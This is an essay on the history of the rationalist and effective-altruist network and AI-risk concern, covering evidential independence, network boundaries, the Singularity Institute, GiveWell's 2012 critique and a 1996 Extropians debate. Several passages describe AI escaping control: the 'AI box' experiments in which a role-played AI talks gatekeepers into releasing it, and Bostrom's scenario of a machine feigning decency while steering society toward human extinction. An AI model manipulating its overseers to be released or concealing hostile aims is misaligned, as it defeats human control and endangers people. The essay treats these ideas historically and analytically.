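# Where the rationalist and effective-altruist network begins in the history of AI risk

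## What it means to draw the network's boundary

The rationalist community is a loose group of writers, programmers and researchers who gathered around LessWrong, a website about reasoning and artificial intelligence that opened in 2009. Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. The two overlap in members and funding, and both have done much to spread the concern, known as AI risk, that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. Their people and organisations form a network, and historians of AI risk often ask whether a given thinker reached the concern independently of it.

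Effective altruists adopted their name only about 2011, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Robin Hanson, who all became important to the network later, were already discussing superintelligent machines on one mailing list in the 1990s. The list belonged to the Extropians, a group of libertarian transhumanists, who believed that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits. A historian can treat what the three men wrote in the 1990s as several separate warnings, rather than a single conversation, only if the network starts in 2009 or 2011 instead of with the mailing list.

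The bodies and names at issue are these:

- 1988: *Extropy*, the magazine that Max More co-founded and around which the Extropians formed. Their mailing list followed.
- 1998: the World Transhumanist Association, which Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce set up as a broader home for transhumanism.
- 2000: the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky founded with Brian and Sabine Atkins to build a "Friendly" self-improving AI. Since 2013 its name has been the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).
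- 2005: the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford.
- 2006: Overcoming Bias, a blog that Hanson started and Yudkowsky wrote for.
- 2009: LessWrong, which grew out of Yudkowsky's posts on that blog.
- About 2011: the name "effective altruism".

The dates for the Singularity Institute, the Oxford institute and Overcoming Bias follow *Timeline of AI safety*, a wiki chronology.

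### Why independence matters as evidence

If six people publish the same warning about AI, a reader who cannot judge the argument herself may still learn something from their agreement, much as a patient learns from a second diagnosis. How much she learns depends on how the six came to their view.

Suppose six people give the same warning, and each independent warning triples the odds that it is right. If all six reached it separately, the odds go up by a factor of 3^6 = 729. If four of them took the idea from a single essay, those four count as one, which leaves three independent origins and a factor of 3^3 = 27. For a reader who began at odds of 1 to 100, the probability that the warning is right rises to about 88 per cent in the first case and about 21 per cent in the second.

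The drop from 729 to 27 rests on the assumption that a copied opinion adds no evidence to the original. Barnett illustrates this in *Belief Dependence* with a logic exam. A student who wants to cheat looks at three classmates' papers and sees that two give the same answer and one gives a different answer. He then remembers seeing one of the two copy from the other, so the majority gives him no reason to favor its answer. The philosopher Adam Elga calls the underlying principle "completely uncontroversial".

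Jennifer Lackey disputes it. As Barnett reports her argument, some people who depend on a source merely repeat it, but others first check the answer, or at least the source's reliability, and their agreement then carries some weight of its own. *When experts disagree* (2006) makes the related objection that the philosopher Alvin Goldman's formal argument for discounting non-independent opinions needs an illegitimate assumption. In the invented case, if each of the three extra people who drew on the essay had examined it carefully enough to multiply the odds by 1.5, the total factor would be about 91 instead of 27.

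Barnett's own proposal is to judge a second opinion by how predictable it is from the first. The second opinion adds nothing if anyone who knew the first could have forecast it with certainty, and it adds more the less certain the forecast. Barnett imagines one person who sexes chickens by their head movements and millions who do it by their strut, with both methods 90 per cent reliable. When the methods disagree, the millions deserve no more trust than the one, even if they have never met, because they are all applying the same rule. Likewise, two authors who make the same argument from the same premises may provide less evidence than two independent warnings would, even if neither had heard of the other.

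Historians seldom know which kind of dependence they are looking at. In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) distinguish shared evidence, such as the same book, from direct discussion and shared background, such as the same training. All three can produce the same pattern of agreement. Dependence does not always weaken a case, because repeated positive results from one instrument of doubtful reliability can make the instrument more believable. The paper also argues that the standard Bayesian tools fail once the sources form even a small social network. Nobody can therefore calculate the true factor for AI risk, and the figures 729 and 27 show only how far counting the people who agree can mislead.

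### Independent origin and independent judgement

Lackey's example of the careful copyist shows why "independent" needs two senses. A thinker has an *independent origin* if they reached the concern before encountering the network's people or texts. A thinker exercises *independent judgement* if they know the network's arguments but assess them without depending on the network for money, a post or standing.

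A person can have independent judgement about the argument without having reached the concern independently, or the reverse. A tenured computer scientist who first meets the argument on LessWrong, works through it and accepts half of it is an example of the first case. An engineer who worried about intelligent machines on her own, and ten years later takes a salary from the Singularity Institute, is an example of the second. Her early notes remain good evidence that someone outside the network could arrive at the concern. Her later endorsements count for less, on Barnett's account, because an institute that hires people who share its concern will predictably employ people who endorse it.

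Independent origin is the harder of the two to establish because it requires showing that something did not happen. *Timeline of AI safety* quotes a 2013 MIRI blog post on the legal scholar Richard Posner, who discussed AI in his book *Catastrophe* (2004). MIRI's writer judged that Posner's analysis "appears to be intellectually independent from the Bostrom-Yudkowsky tradition", and noted that he worried about machines that become self-aware and refuse to take orders. An unfamiliar argument is some evidence that Posner reached his concern independently, but it cannot establish what he had read.

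### The boundary specification problem

Both definitions mention "the network", so neither works until someone has decided who is in it. Sociologists call this the boundary specification problem, which Edward Laumann, Peter Marsden and David Prensky set out in 1983. *Effects of missing data in social networks* (Kossinets, 2008) summarises the approaches they found. In the *realist* approach, the members set the boundary, and the network exists only to the extent that they consciously experience it as one. In the *nominalist* approach, the researcher sets the boundary with a rule that suits the question, such as including everyone who held a certain post. Kossinets also describes an *empiricist* approach, which records who actually dealt with whom in some setting. This became practical for large networks only when email and online communities began to leave records.

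Researchers use the word "realist" in different ways. In *On Network Theory*, Borgatti and Halgin (2011) use it for someone who thinks there is one true network that researchers should find. They regard this as a beginner's mistake, and say much of the worry about boundaries comes from confusing networks with groups. A group such as a street gang has insiders and outsiders, so a researcher can get its boundary wrong, but a network has no natural boundary. Researchers should decide whom to include based on their research question and the theory they are testing.

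The choice of boundary can still distort the findings. In one of Kossinets's illustrations, leaving one well-connected person out of a network of seven lowers the average number of ties per person by about a quarter. In another, leaving out one shared activity can split the network into unconnected pieces. A historian who overlooks a single mailing list could likewise find two independent circles where there was one. Nowell, Velez and colleagues, in *Studying Networks in Complex Problem Domains*, accordingly treat network findings as a direct reflection of who and what the researcher counted.

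Small, Perry and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Boundary Specification Problem in Network Analysis* that the validity of network data depends on how well the boundary fits the social process under study. This section concerns two processes. Independent origin is a question about how an idea spread, so the relevant ties are reading, correspondence and talk. Independent judgement is a question about pressure on what people conclude, which comes through salaries, grants and reputation. A boundary that suits one question may well be wrong for the other.

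### Later names and earlier people

Applying a later name to earlier people is anachronistic. Calling someone who contributed to the Extropians list in 1996 an effective altruist credits him with commitments he may never have held, such as comparing charities by their results per dollar. It also makes the movement seem older and more deliberate than it was. A realist boundary protects against this error because people can't feel they belong to a movement that doesn't exist yet.

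It does not prevent the opposite error of treating a new name as a new group. When the Singularity Institute became MIRI in 2013, it kept its founder and its subject. Nobody would count warnings its staff published in 2012 and 2014 as the work of two independent institutes. Communities change names too. *Timeline of AI safety* describes AI safety work as closely tied to transhumanism from 2000 to 2012 and separating from it after that. Even if the periods are right, a separation in 2013 would not make the ideas of 2013 independent of the transhumanists, because the people who left could take the ideas with them.

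The practical remedy is to describe people by the names they used at the time and to settle separately what ties they had.

### Field and network

A field consists of people who work on the same problem, while a network consists of people with ties to one another. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, count a research project as part of the field of AI safety if and only if it is directed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems. By that definition, a statistician who studies biased hiring software works in AI safety even if she has never heard of LessWrong. Someone who joined effective altruism to pay for malaria nets is in the network but not in the field.

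The separation between field and network is not perfectly clean, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini also take a field to be a recognisably cohesive community of researchers, and cohesion implies some ties. But it prevents the common mistake of treating work on the same problem as a sign of personal ties. *Timeline of AI safety*, a chronology of the field, lists the mathematician Norbert Wiener's 1960 article and Posner's book in the same table as the Singularity Institute's publications, though this is no evidence that the writers knew one another.

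### Five tests of membership

Marin and Wellman (2011), in *Social Network Analysis*, list three rules for deciding whom to include in a network, which they credit to Laumann and his colleagues. A researcher can include people who held certain positions, people who attended certain events, or people with ties to those already included. These rules can be adapted to the history of AI risk as three tests of membership. Two further tests are the members' own view of who belongs and the content of their work.

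The *self-description* test counts people as members if they apply the network's name to themselves. A blogger who wrote in 2013 that she was an effective altruist passes. Nobody passes before 2009, so failing the test in 1998 doesn't indicate whether a person had ties to the later members.

*Shared people* means that the same individuals were active in two groups. Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute and later wrote the posts that LessWrong grew out of, so the two are linked regardless of what their members called themselves.

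*Shared forum* means that people wrote or read in the same place, as Hanson and Yudkowsky both did on Overcoming Bias. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because, as *Network Analysis in Communication Research* (2026) cautions, a link inferred from shared affiliation or behaviour does not show that two parties knew one another or agreed. A mailing list can have hundreds of subscribers but only a few dozen who ever write, so an archive of replies is better evidence than a list of subscribers.

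*Shared money or posts* covers grants, salaries and board seats. In 2017, for example, Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, granted MIRI $3.75 million. Such ties are more direct evidence about whether people judge independently than about where their views came from, since grants often go to people who already hold the view.

*Shared ideas* means that one party's argument appears in another's work. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any sufficiently advanced AI would seek to preserve itself and acquire resources, and Bostrom later defended the idea as part of his "instrumental convergence" thesis. Bostrom's later use of the paper cannot have influenced Omohundro's writing of it. A citation or an unusual shared term is much stronger evidence of a tie than resemblance alone. Borgatti and Halgin observe that similar beliefs may lead people to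 form ties or may result from ties they already have. Two people can also arrive at the same idea with no tie at all.

People can pass some of these tests and fail others. Marin and Wellman warn against treating membership as all or nothing, because some members are more committed or have more ties than others. But anyone counting independent warnings still has to classify each person as inside or outside the network.

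### Four places to draw the line

The *label boundary* includes only people who called themselves rationalists or effective altruists. The *organisational boundary* includes the Singularity Institute and any organisation that shared staff, money or a forum with it. The *transhumanist boundary* adds the organised transhumanists, and the *influence boundary* adds everyone whose ideas the network used or who used the network's ideas.

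The six invented authors illustrate the difference. Ines and Jonas call themselves rationalists. Karl worked for the Singularity Institute in 2003 and left before LessWrong opened. Lena posted to the Extropians list in 1995 and then lost interest. Milo published a book in 1970 that the network later drew on. Nora has no connection with any of them. If everyone inside a boundary counts as one origin, and each origin triples the odds, the results are as follows.

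| Boundary | Earliest date | Authors inside | Origins | Factor | Probability, from odds of 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | about 2009 | Ines, Jonas | 5 | 243 | 71% |
| Organisational | 2000 | the same, and Karl | 4 | 81 | 45% |
| Transhumanist | 1988 | the same, and Lena | 3 | 27 | 21% |
| Influence | none | the same, and Milo | 2 | 9 | 8% |

Each boundary can give the wrong result. The label boundary treats Karl as a separate origin even if Jonas learned the whole argument from him. Under the transhumanist boundary, Lena is no longer counted as a separate origin, even if she had worked out her view before she joined the list. Her membership shows only that she had an opportunity to copy it.

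The influence boundary needs the most care. Milo cannot have copied from people who began writing long after his book came out. Neither can the British mathematician I. J. Good, a real example, who described an "intelligence explosion" in 1965. Good's warning still counts as an origin if later writers took it up, but their warnings don't count as additional origins to the extent that they got the idea from him. The boundary also becomes less useful over time, because Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the network's arguments to a wide public in 2014, and very few people who have written about AI risk since then can have avoided them.

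## The Singularity Institute, LessWrong and effective altruism, 2000 to 2014

### The founding of the Singularity Institute

Every history of the network includes the Singularity Institute, but they don't all agree on when it began. S. J. Beard and Phil Torres, in their history of the study of existential risk, give 2005, but documents from the time show that the institute already existed by 2001. On 8 April 2001 Yudkowsky told the Extropians list, in *SingInst receives tax-exempt status!* (2001), that the institute was now a public charity and could accept tax-deductible donations. By 25 April he had also added a note to his older manifesto, *The Plan to Singularity* (1999), dating the institute's creation to July 2000. The institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) also dates its work from 2000. The 2005 date may come from the institute's move from the Atlanta area to California in February of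 that year, or from descriptions that date its focus on existential risk to 2005.

Whether the institute began in 2000 or 2005 matters when counting independent warnings. Posner's *Catastrophe* came out in November 2004, so he could not have drawn on the work of an institute founded in 2005. But the institute began in 2000 and was publishing on unsafe AI by 2001, so he could have.

The founders first aimed to bring about superintelligence quickly. On 1 January 2000 Yudkowsky posted version 1.0 of *The Plan to Singularity* to the Extropians mailing list and two others. He used "the Singularity" to mean the technological creation of an intelligence greater than any human's. He planned to reach it by building a "seed AI", a program that starts out less capable than a person but can redesign itself, then use its improved abilities to redesign itself again. He set 2010 as the target date but preferred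 2005.

Yudkowsky was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and machines at the scale of molecules, was the technology most likely to wipe out the human race. He believed a superintelligence could prevent that if it arrived first. So he was already worried about human extinction in 2000, but he saw AI as protection against it rather than the cause.

The rest of the plan followed from the need for speed. Volunteers would write the core of the AI as open-source software, and companies would build an industry on it by selling tools that made programming cheaper. A non-profit institute, with one or two full-time developers at first, would pay for the prototype. Yudkowsky advised supporters to oppose any regulation of AI development and to evade any that passed. He thought some laws might force the project to move to Australia or, if necessary, China. Once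 the institute existed, he dropped the open-source plan and expected a private research team to design the seed AI.

### The turn to safety

*The Plan to Singularity* describes a seed AI that improves itself to the level "where it can decide what to do next". Letting the AI decide makes sense only if a mind far more intelligent than ours will also choose well. Yudkowsky gave up this assumption sometime between 2000 and 2003, according to the Timelines wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, and came to think that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality.

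The change was gradual. In April 2001 the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, published a longer version of the tax announcement, *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. In it Yudkowsky wrote that the institute's long-term purpose was "to directly implement the Singularity" by building the seed AI, and that it was starting to promote "Friendly AI", meaning AI with benevolent goals, to other AI projects. Two months later he finished *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a long technical study of how to design such goals. It opens with the question of whether an artificial mind would be helpful or hostile, and treats the answer as depending on the designers' decisions. At this stage the institute treated safety as a requirement for the machine it meant to build, not as a reason to delay building it.

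Yudkowsky later judged his younger self harshly. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, he describes himself in 2001 as fighting a rearguard action, repairing his strategy whenever someone challenged it and finding new justifications for the same plan. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he dates the turning point to late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and saw what was wrong with them. He wrote both essays years afterwards as lessons in how to admit error, and such lessons benefit from a clear turning point. But the 2001 announcement does support his description of himself as adding safety to an unchanged plan.

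The institute's official statements of purpose moved more slowly than its founder. Timelines gives the wording from its tax filings:

| Years | Stated purpose |
|---|---|
| 2000–2006 | Create a Friendly, self-improving AI |
| 2007–2009 | Develop safe, stable, self-modifying general AI, and foster a community of researchers |
| 2010–2012 | Develop the theory of safe self-improving AI, and improve humanity's chance of surviving future technology |
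| 2013–2015 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact |

Even the 2013 version allowed the institute to build such an intelligence itself "as necessary". The institute's first warning can reasonably be dated to June 2001, when Yudkowsky published on how AI could turn out hostile, or to late 2002, when he applied the worry to his own designs. *The Plan to Singularity*, the first document in which he described the institute, is too early to count as the first warning in either sense.

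### From SL4 to LessWrong

The institute's early supporters met on mailing lists. Yudkowsky, who had been posting to the Extropians list for some years, started a list for "Singularitarians" in March 1999. Another list, SL4, followed in February 2000, five months before the institute was founded. Its name stands for "Shock Level Four", the top of a scale Yudkowsky had devised to rank future technologies by how startling people find them. Subscribers discussed transhumanism, superintelligent AI and existential risk.

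Yudkowsky also tested whether people could keep a dangerous AI confined. In his "AI box" experiments, he played an AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. Two gatekeepers let him out in 2002, and a third, Carl Shulman, did so in August 2005. By 2012, Shulman was outlining a paper on AI risk with the institute's director and Nick Beckstead, who had helped choose effective altruism's name.

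In April 2003 Yudkowsky told SL4 that the institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers". He hoped to attract the programmers with a book on rationality. The book probably became the Sequences, a long series of posts about reasoning. He began the series on Overcoming Bias, the blog Hanson had started, and completed it in April 2009. He seeded LessWrong, which he opened in February 2009, with those posts.

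If that reading of the 2003 message is correct, the rationalist community began partly as a recruitment effort for the Singularity Institute. The institute's own account of 2009 supports this. In it, the staff listed LessWrong among their accomplishments, called it a key venue for recruitment, and reported that many of their visiting fellows had first heard of the institute through the site. In 2010 Yudkowsky began publishing a Harry Potter novel about scientific reasoning, and several of the institute's larger donors first heard of the institute through the novel. In 2012 the institute was setting up the Center for Applied Rationality, a separate body to teach the same skills.

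The institute therefore fails only one of the five tests of membership in the rationalist community. It fails that one because its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called himself a Singularitarian in 2000, before the rationalist community existed. Yudkowsky was a central figure in both the institute and the community. He held a research post at the institute, which recruited from LessWrong's readers, and he had been writing about Friendly AI for eight years when LessWrong opened. The forums ran in sequence from SL4 through Overcoming Bias to LessWrong.

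Applied strictly, the label boundary places the warning in *Creating Friendly AI* outside the network and the warning in Yudkowsky's LessWrong posts inside it, which counts Yudkowsky as two independent sources. Including everything written by anyone who later adopted the label would fix this, but it would also bring in the messages Yudkowsky sent to the Extropians in the 1990s, so the boundary would no longer start in 2009.

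### Effective altruism's separate beginnings

Effective altruism grew out of a different question, how to give money away well. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell, which investigates charities and recommends the few it thinks accomplish most with a donation. It at first concentrated on specific areas such as international aid. In 2009 the philosopher Toby Ord started Giving What We Can at Oxford. Its members pledge a tenth of their income to effective charities. EA Forum's *History of effective altruism* traces the arguments behind Giving What We Can to moral philosophers such as Peter Singer and Peter Unger, who held that people in rich countries must do far more for the world's poor. Neither GiveWell nor Giving What We Can set out to deal with AI.

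In February 2011 some of the same Oxford circle quietly launched 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers and is named after the length of a working life. The Oxford group had now moved beyond charity, but it had no good word for the people it was trying to attract. William MacAskill, who worked with Ord at Giving What We Can, tells the story in *The history of the term ‘effective altruism’* (2014), drawing on his old emails. The usual term had been the joking "super-hardcore do-gooder", and on 13 October 2011 he complained to colleagues that the lack of a better name was an obstacle.

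The two organisations also needed a legal parent so that they could employ staff, and they voted on its name on 5 December 2011. MacAskill lists 17 voters, though he is not certain the list is complete, and none of the Singularity Institute's founders or directors is among them. Of the 15 names proposed, four contained the word "rational", including Centre for Rational Altruism. Centre for Effective Altruism won by a clear margin.

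The organisers had not planned for the name to spread as it did. MacAskill had expected the centre to have no public presence, and he thought "effective altruism" too abstract to catch on. Mark Lee, who was among the voters, and Geoff Anders disagreed, and he later conceded that they had been right. For more than a year "effective altruism" was one name among several. In March 2012 the blogger Jeff Kaufman, in *A Name for a Movement?*, listed it beside "optimal philanthropy", "smart giving" and others, and leaned towards "smart giving" or "effective giving". GiveWell used "rational altruism" for a time. Kaufman added in February 2013 that the community seemed to have settled on "effective altruism". MacAskill credits a talk by Singer that went online in May 2013 with establishing the term.

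The phrase "effective altruism" is older. Readers of MacAskill's account pointed out that Yudkowsky had used "effective altruist" in 2007, and that an SL4 wiki contributor had created a page called "EffectiveAltruism" in January 2003. One of them noted that Ord and others at the centre had read LessWrong, and doubted that people in Oxford had come up with the term independently.

The phrase is weak evidence of borrowing, because it consists of two ordinary words. MacAskill's colleagues arrived at it by combining adjectives such as "effective", "efficient" and "rational" with nouns such as "altruism", "benevolence" and "charity", a method that will eventually produce a phrase somebody has used before. Yudkowsky agreed, replying that such coincidences are unsurprising and that crediting him with the term might be too generous. Better evidence of a tie is that some of the people who named effective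 altruism had already read the rationalists' work by 2011.

### GiveWell and the institute before 2012

Contact between the two groups began before effective altruism had its name. GiveWell's followers kept asking what it thought of the Singularity Institute, and Karnofsky answered in a June 2010 GiveWell blog post, *Singularity Summit*, named after the institute's annual conference. He believed that AI carried enormous risks and benefits, and he thought it was a shame that people laughed at the subject. He found that the values of the community around LessWrong "overlap strongly with ours", but he did not think the institute was a good place to donate.

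Beckstead, then a philosophy student, argued with him in the comments. Karnofsky suspected that the case for such charities resembled "Pascal's mugging". In this thought experiment, a stranger demands money and promises, without evidence, a reward so large that even a tiny chance of receiving it seems to justify paying.

Beckstead compared the donor with a voter. In some American swing states, a single vote has roughly a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and nobody thinks a person who votes there has been tricked. An effort with the same chance of cutting the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would reduce the risk by 1 in a billion on average, which Beckstead believed a lifetime of donations could achieve. He admitted the comparison was imperfect, because a voter can count on many others to vote, while few people were working on extinction.

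Karnofsky replied that he did not object to small probabilities. He would pay to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he trusted the figure. But he had no figure for the institute that he could trust, and no way to settle on a probability low enough to justify saying no.

Karnofsky kept investigating, and in February 2011 he interviewed members of the institute's staff about their projects, including a panel of experts to review the evidence on subjects such as diet (Karnofsky, 2011). That spring and summer he corresponded at length with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the institute's donors (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011). Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, joined their first telephone call. Tallinn suggested that researchers might develop "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly. Karnofsky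 doubted that anyone could usefully design safeguards so far ahead of the technology, and compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

In May 2012 Karnofsky explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. He raised three objections to its case and then discussed the organisation itself.

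Karnofsky began with the institute's proposed solution, an AI with a "Friendly" goal. He put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent if the institute's researchers designed such an AI and switched it on, even if they believed they had proved it safe and had 100 of the world's best-qualified people check the proof. Complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct the mistakes, he argued, and by the institute's own reasoning a small mistake here would be fatal.

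Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a "tool". Google Maps is an example: it scores the possible routes and shows the driver the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. An "agent" would make the same calculation and then carry out the best option itself. Almost all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected that highly capable AI could too. Researchers could then use it to study safety and test ideas before anyone built an agent. He thought the institute simply assumed that advanced AI would be an agent, and that it made matters worse by encouraging people to build agents.

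Finally, he argued that the institute's work would be useful only in a very specific future. If AI improved step by step, people would have far better tools and knowledge by the time they needed a theory of Friendliness, and any theory developed earlier would be obsolete. He thought there was a more than 90 per cent chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant. He concluded that the institute would most likely have no effect on the risk of extinction, but that if it did have an effect, it would increase the risk.

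Karnofsky was blunter about the organisation. He said that it had few impressive endorsements, and that its staff seemed to believe they were more rational than other people without having the achievements to show for it. He also said they spent much of their time on things other than AI research. In 2009 the institute had lost $118,803 to theft, about 22 per cent of that year's budget of $541,080. Karnofsky advised donors who cared about existential risk to put their money in a fund for later use.

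Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, had read a draft and agreed that each complaint was either correct, especially about past competence, or one that the institute had never clearly answered in writing. He authorised nearly 14,000 words as the institute's answer, including his full response, *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, and a separate essay by Yudkowsky on tools and agents.

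They did not accept that building tools instead of agents would solve the problem. A tool can have hidden flaws that cause havoc, they replied, and finding those flaws takes the same expertise as making an agent safe. They also argued that commercial and other incentives would push developers towards agents. Even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. Muehlhauser added that there was reason for concern even without a sudden leap in AI, because machines would eventually do most tasks and would not necessarily do them as people wished. The research was missing because the institute had lacked the money and people for a serious research team, and had spent its early years building a movement instead. It had also won court judgments against the two former employees responsible for the theft.

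The reply about the seventh team is a good answer to the claim that tools alone would make the world safe, but Karnofsky had not claimed that. He had proposed using tools to learn how to build safer agents, and Muehlhauser accepted that a safety team might do so if it found a safe way. Karnofsky still did not recommend the institute, and he argued in his follow-up that the broader its mission, the more impressive it would have to be.

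Karnofsky's remarks about donors are better evidence of two groups than the quarrel itself, since Hanson and Yudkowsky had also argued about AI for weeks in 2008 on the blog they shared. Karnofsky contrasted supporters of GiveWell's top charities with supporters of the Singularity Institute, and thought the argument from tiny probabilities lay behind many of their differences. Their money was also separate. The institute's best-known backers came from the technology business. The investor Peter Thiel matched up to $100,000 of donations in the winter of 2005–06, and Tallinn and Edwin Evans matched up to $125,000 five years later.

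The two groups nevertheless shared a forum. Karnofsky published the critique only on LessWrong, because he believed everyone interested would see it there. He had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them. In 2010 he had written that all he knew of the subject came from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and conversation with the institute's president, so his concern about AI did not arise independently. He still judged the institute independently, because he knew its arguments well and received no salary or grant from it.

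### How the two groups joined

Over the next two years the institute moved closer to effective altruism. It sold its conference to Singularity University, a separate organisation, in December 2012 and renamed itself MIRI in January 2013. In April 2013 it announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematical research. Timelines credits Muehlhauser with improving its relations with the effective altruism movement.

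It is hard to date the merger from what people called themselves. Once the name "effective altruism" had settled in early 2013, people could call themselves effective altruists, rationalists or both, and some kept the names separate long afterwards. In June 2024 a member of the movement was still arguing on its forum that it was foolish to distance effective altruism from rationality.

The overlap in people is clearer. Beckstead, who had defended existential-risk charities on GiveWell's blog in 2010, voted on the name in 2011 and worked on the paper with Muehlhauser and Shulman. Amy Willey Labenz uncovered the theft at the Singularity Institute as an intern, became its chief operating officer and produced its conferences until 2012. She later organised the effective altruists' main conference in some years.

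By 2013 the groups were also meeting in person. Timelines' *Timeline of effective altruism* lists an Effective Altruism Summit from 30 June to 6 July that year. That summer the effective altruist Peter Hurford posted three sceptical essays on existential risk to LessWrong, so effective altruists were by then having some of their internal arguments on the rationalists' website.

Karnofsky and the institute's leaders kept talking. Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013) records that he questioned Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser about their staff and plans in October 2013. The three met again in January 2014 to discuss existential risk (Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky and Karnofsky 2014). Yudkowsky said he had learned most of what he knew of Karnofsky's opinions on the subject from the Effective Altruism Summit. Less than two years earlier, Karnofsky had written that he had never interacted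 with Yudkowsky.

They still differed on ideas. Karnofsky said in January 2014 that the right thing to care about was global catastrophic risks, which include disasters humanity would survive, and he questioned whether existential risks were a sharply separate category. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that "for some time" he had thought Pascal's mugging was the main disagreement between himself and most of MIRI's supporters, which suggests that he no longer thought so.

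The large grants began only after 2014. GiveWell Labs, the project under which Karnofsky had assessed the institute, grew into Open Philanthropy, which decided to make AI safety a focus in 2016, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. The EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* reports that by July 2022 MIRI had received more than $14.7 million from Open Philanthropy and over $670,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which pool donations from the movement. Individual effective altruists may well have donated earlier, but a claim that the two groups had merged by 2014 has to rest on people, meetings and a shared forum.

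Effective altruism got its name in 2011, but that year is a poor cut-off for either kind of independence. It is too late for tracing where an idea came from, since Karnofsky and Beckstead were already discussing the institute's arguments in 2010, and an effective altruist who first wrote about AI after that could easily have learned of it from LessWrong. Financial pressure on people's judgement came later than 2011. In 2012 GiveWell could tell donors to withhold their money from the institute without risking its own income, and MIRI had no large grant from effective altruists to lose until several years later.

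## The Extropians

Yudkowsky posted his plan for the Singularity Institute to the Extropians' mailing list in January 2000, after writing to the list for more than three years. Bostrom and Hanson had argued there in 1996 about whether a hostile machine could wipe out humanity. If the network begins with that list, its first warnings about AI came at least four years before the institute, from a group that mostly wanted more technology sooner.

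### The magazine, the institute and the list

Max More co-founded *Extropy* in 1988. He and another graduate student then started the Extropy Institute with no money, as he recalled in a comment on the Roots of Progress newsletter. "Extropy" was the group's word for the opposite of decay. The group's creed, *The Extropian Principles, v. 3.0* (More, 1998), defines it as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement. An earlier version, *The Extropian Principles V. 2.01* (More, 1992), opens with "boundless expansion", which meant seeking more intelligence and personal power, an unlimited lifespan, and an end to natural and social limits on what a person can become.

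The Extropians were also libertarians, who trusted markets and voluntary agreements more than governments. Other transhumanists later broke with them over politics. The institute closed in 2006, but the list continued on a new platform. It still had active subscribers in April 2026, when Clark (2026) sent it *Human extinction outlook*, a message about forecasts of the Singularity.

A searchable archive holds about 256,000 messages from the old and new lists. About 2,000 people wrote roughly 130,000 of these on the original list over some eight years. They discussed AI, nanotechnology, Mars, politics and cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them.

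### The 1996 argument about hostile machines

In August 1996 several subscribers discussed whether humans would have to compete with their own creations, in the thread *Thinking about the future*. Anders Sandberg, a Swedish student who later worked with Bostrom at Oxford, thought people and machines would mostly occupy different niches. More replied on 26 August that they might share a niche for a time. He argued that superintelligent programs would probably arrive before good robots and would run on the computer networks that people depended on. The programs would need humans for physical work, but could still exert "massive extortionary power". He concluded that researchers should pay attention to the values they built into such machines.

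Hanson replied the same day, arguing that More gave values too much weight and institutions too little. He wrote that the United States is usually at peace with Mexico for reasons that have little to do with how much Americans value Mexican lives. Armies deter other armies, laws deter criminals, and people need one another. He saw little to fear from AIs that owned property, had allies and were not enslaved, except that they might do a person's job better for less money.

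Sandberg agreed with More that values mattered, but thought they might be hard to program. He preferred the novelist David Brin's idea that people could raise AIs somewhat like children.

Bostrom, writing from the London School of Economics, took several messages to establish what Hanson meant. On 30 August Bostrom asked whether a somewhat malicious AI would really leave humans alone because harming them was illegal. Hanson said yes, because in the worst case people would hunt down and kill the AI, and perhaps its kin.

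On 3 September Bostrom explained why he disagreed. People could switch off a moderately clever machine that misbehaved in a laboratory, he wrote, but transhumanists were talking about one a million times faster than a human brain. Such a machine might appear perfectly decent while steering a whole society through suggestions that seemed reasonable. Its ability to do this would depend on how much psychology and sociology remained for it to discover. He thought a single malicious machine of this kind could probably annihilate humanity within decades.

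Hanson accepted that humans would be at the mercy of a hostile machine if the rest of the world were far behind it, but he denied that any AI would get so far ahead. He expected AIs to police each other. The next day Bostrom gave two reasons for doubt. The first, which he attributed to another subscriber, Dan Clemmensen, was that an AI clever enough to improve its own design could use each improvement to find the next, and might win before anyone knew they were competing with it. The second was that even if progress were slow, later AIs might be descendants of the first one and inherit its values, so they would have no reason to restrain it.

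Bostrom also listed ways the first machine might turn out bad. Its builders could make a mistake, or a powerful group could build it for military or commercial ends. Very intelligent minds might also all conclude that the world would be better without humans, and he wondered whether people should let it happen in that case.

Bostrom's argument about inherited values is the stronger reply to Hanson, because it doesn't require a sudden leap. But he and Hanson were both discussing a machine that wanted to do harm. Clemmensen dropped that assumption on 3 September. He wrote that a self-improving AI that wanted to destroy humanity would need weeks to do it, and that one without the active goal of preserving humanity was "likely to destroy humanity as a side effect". He hoped the machine would develop a morality that protected people, and was still trying to work out how transhumanists could help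 bring that about.

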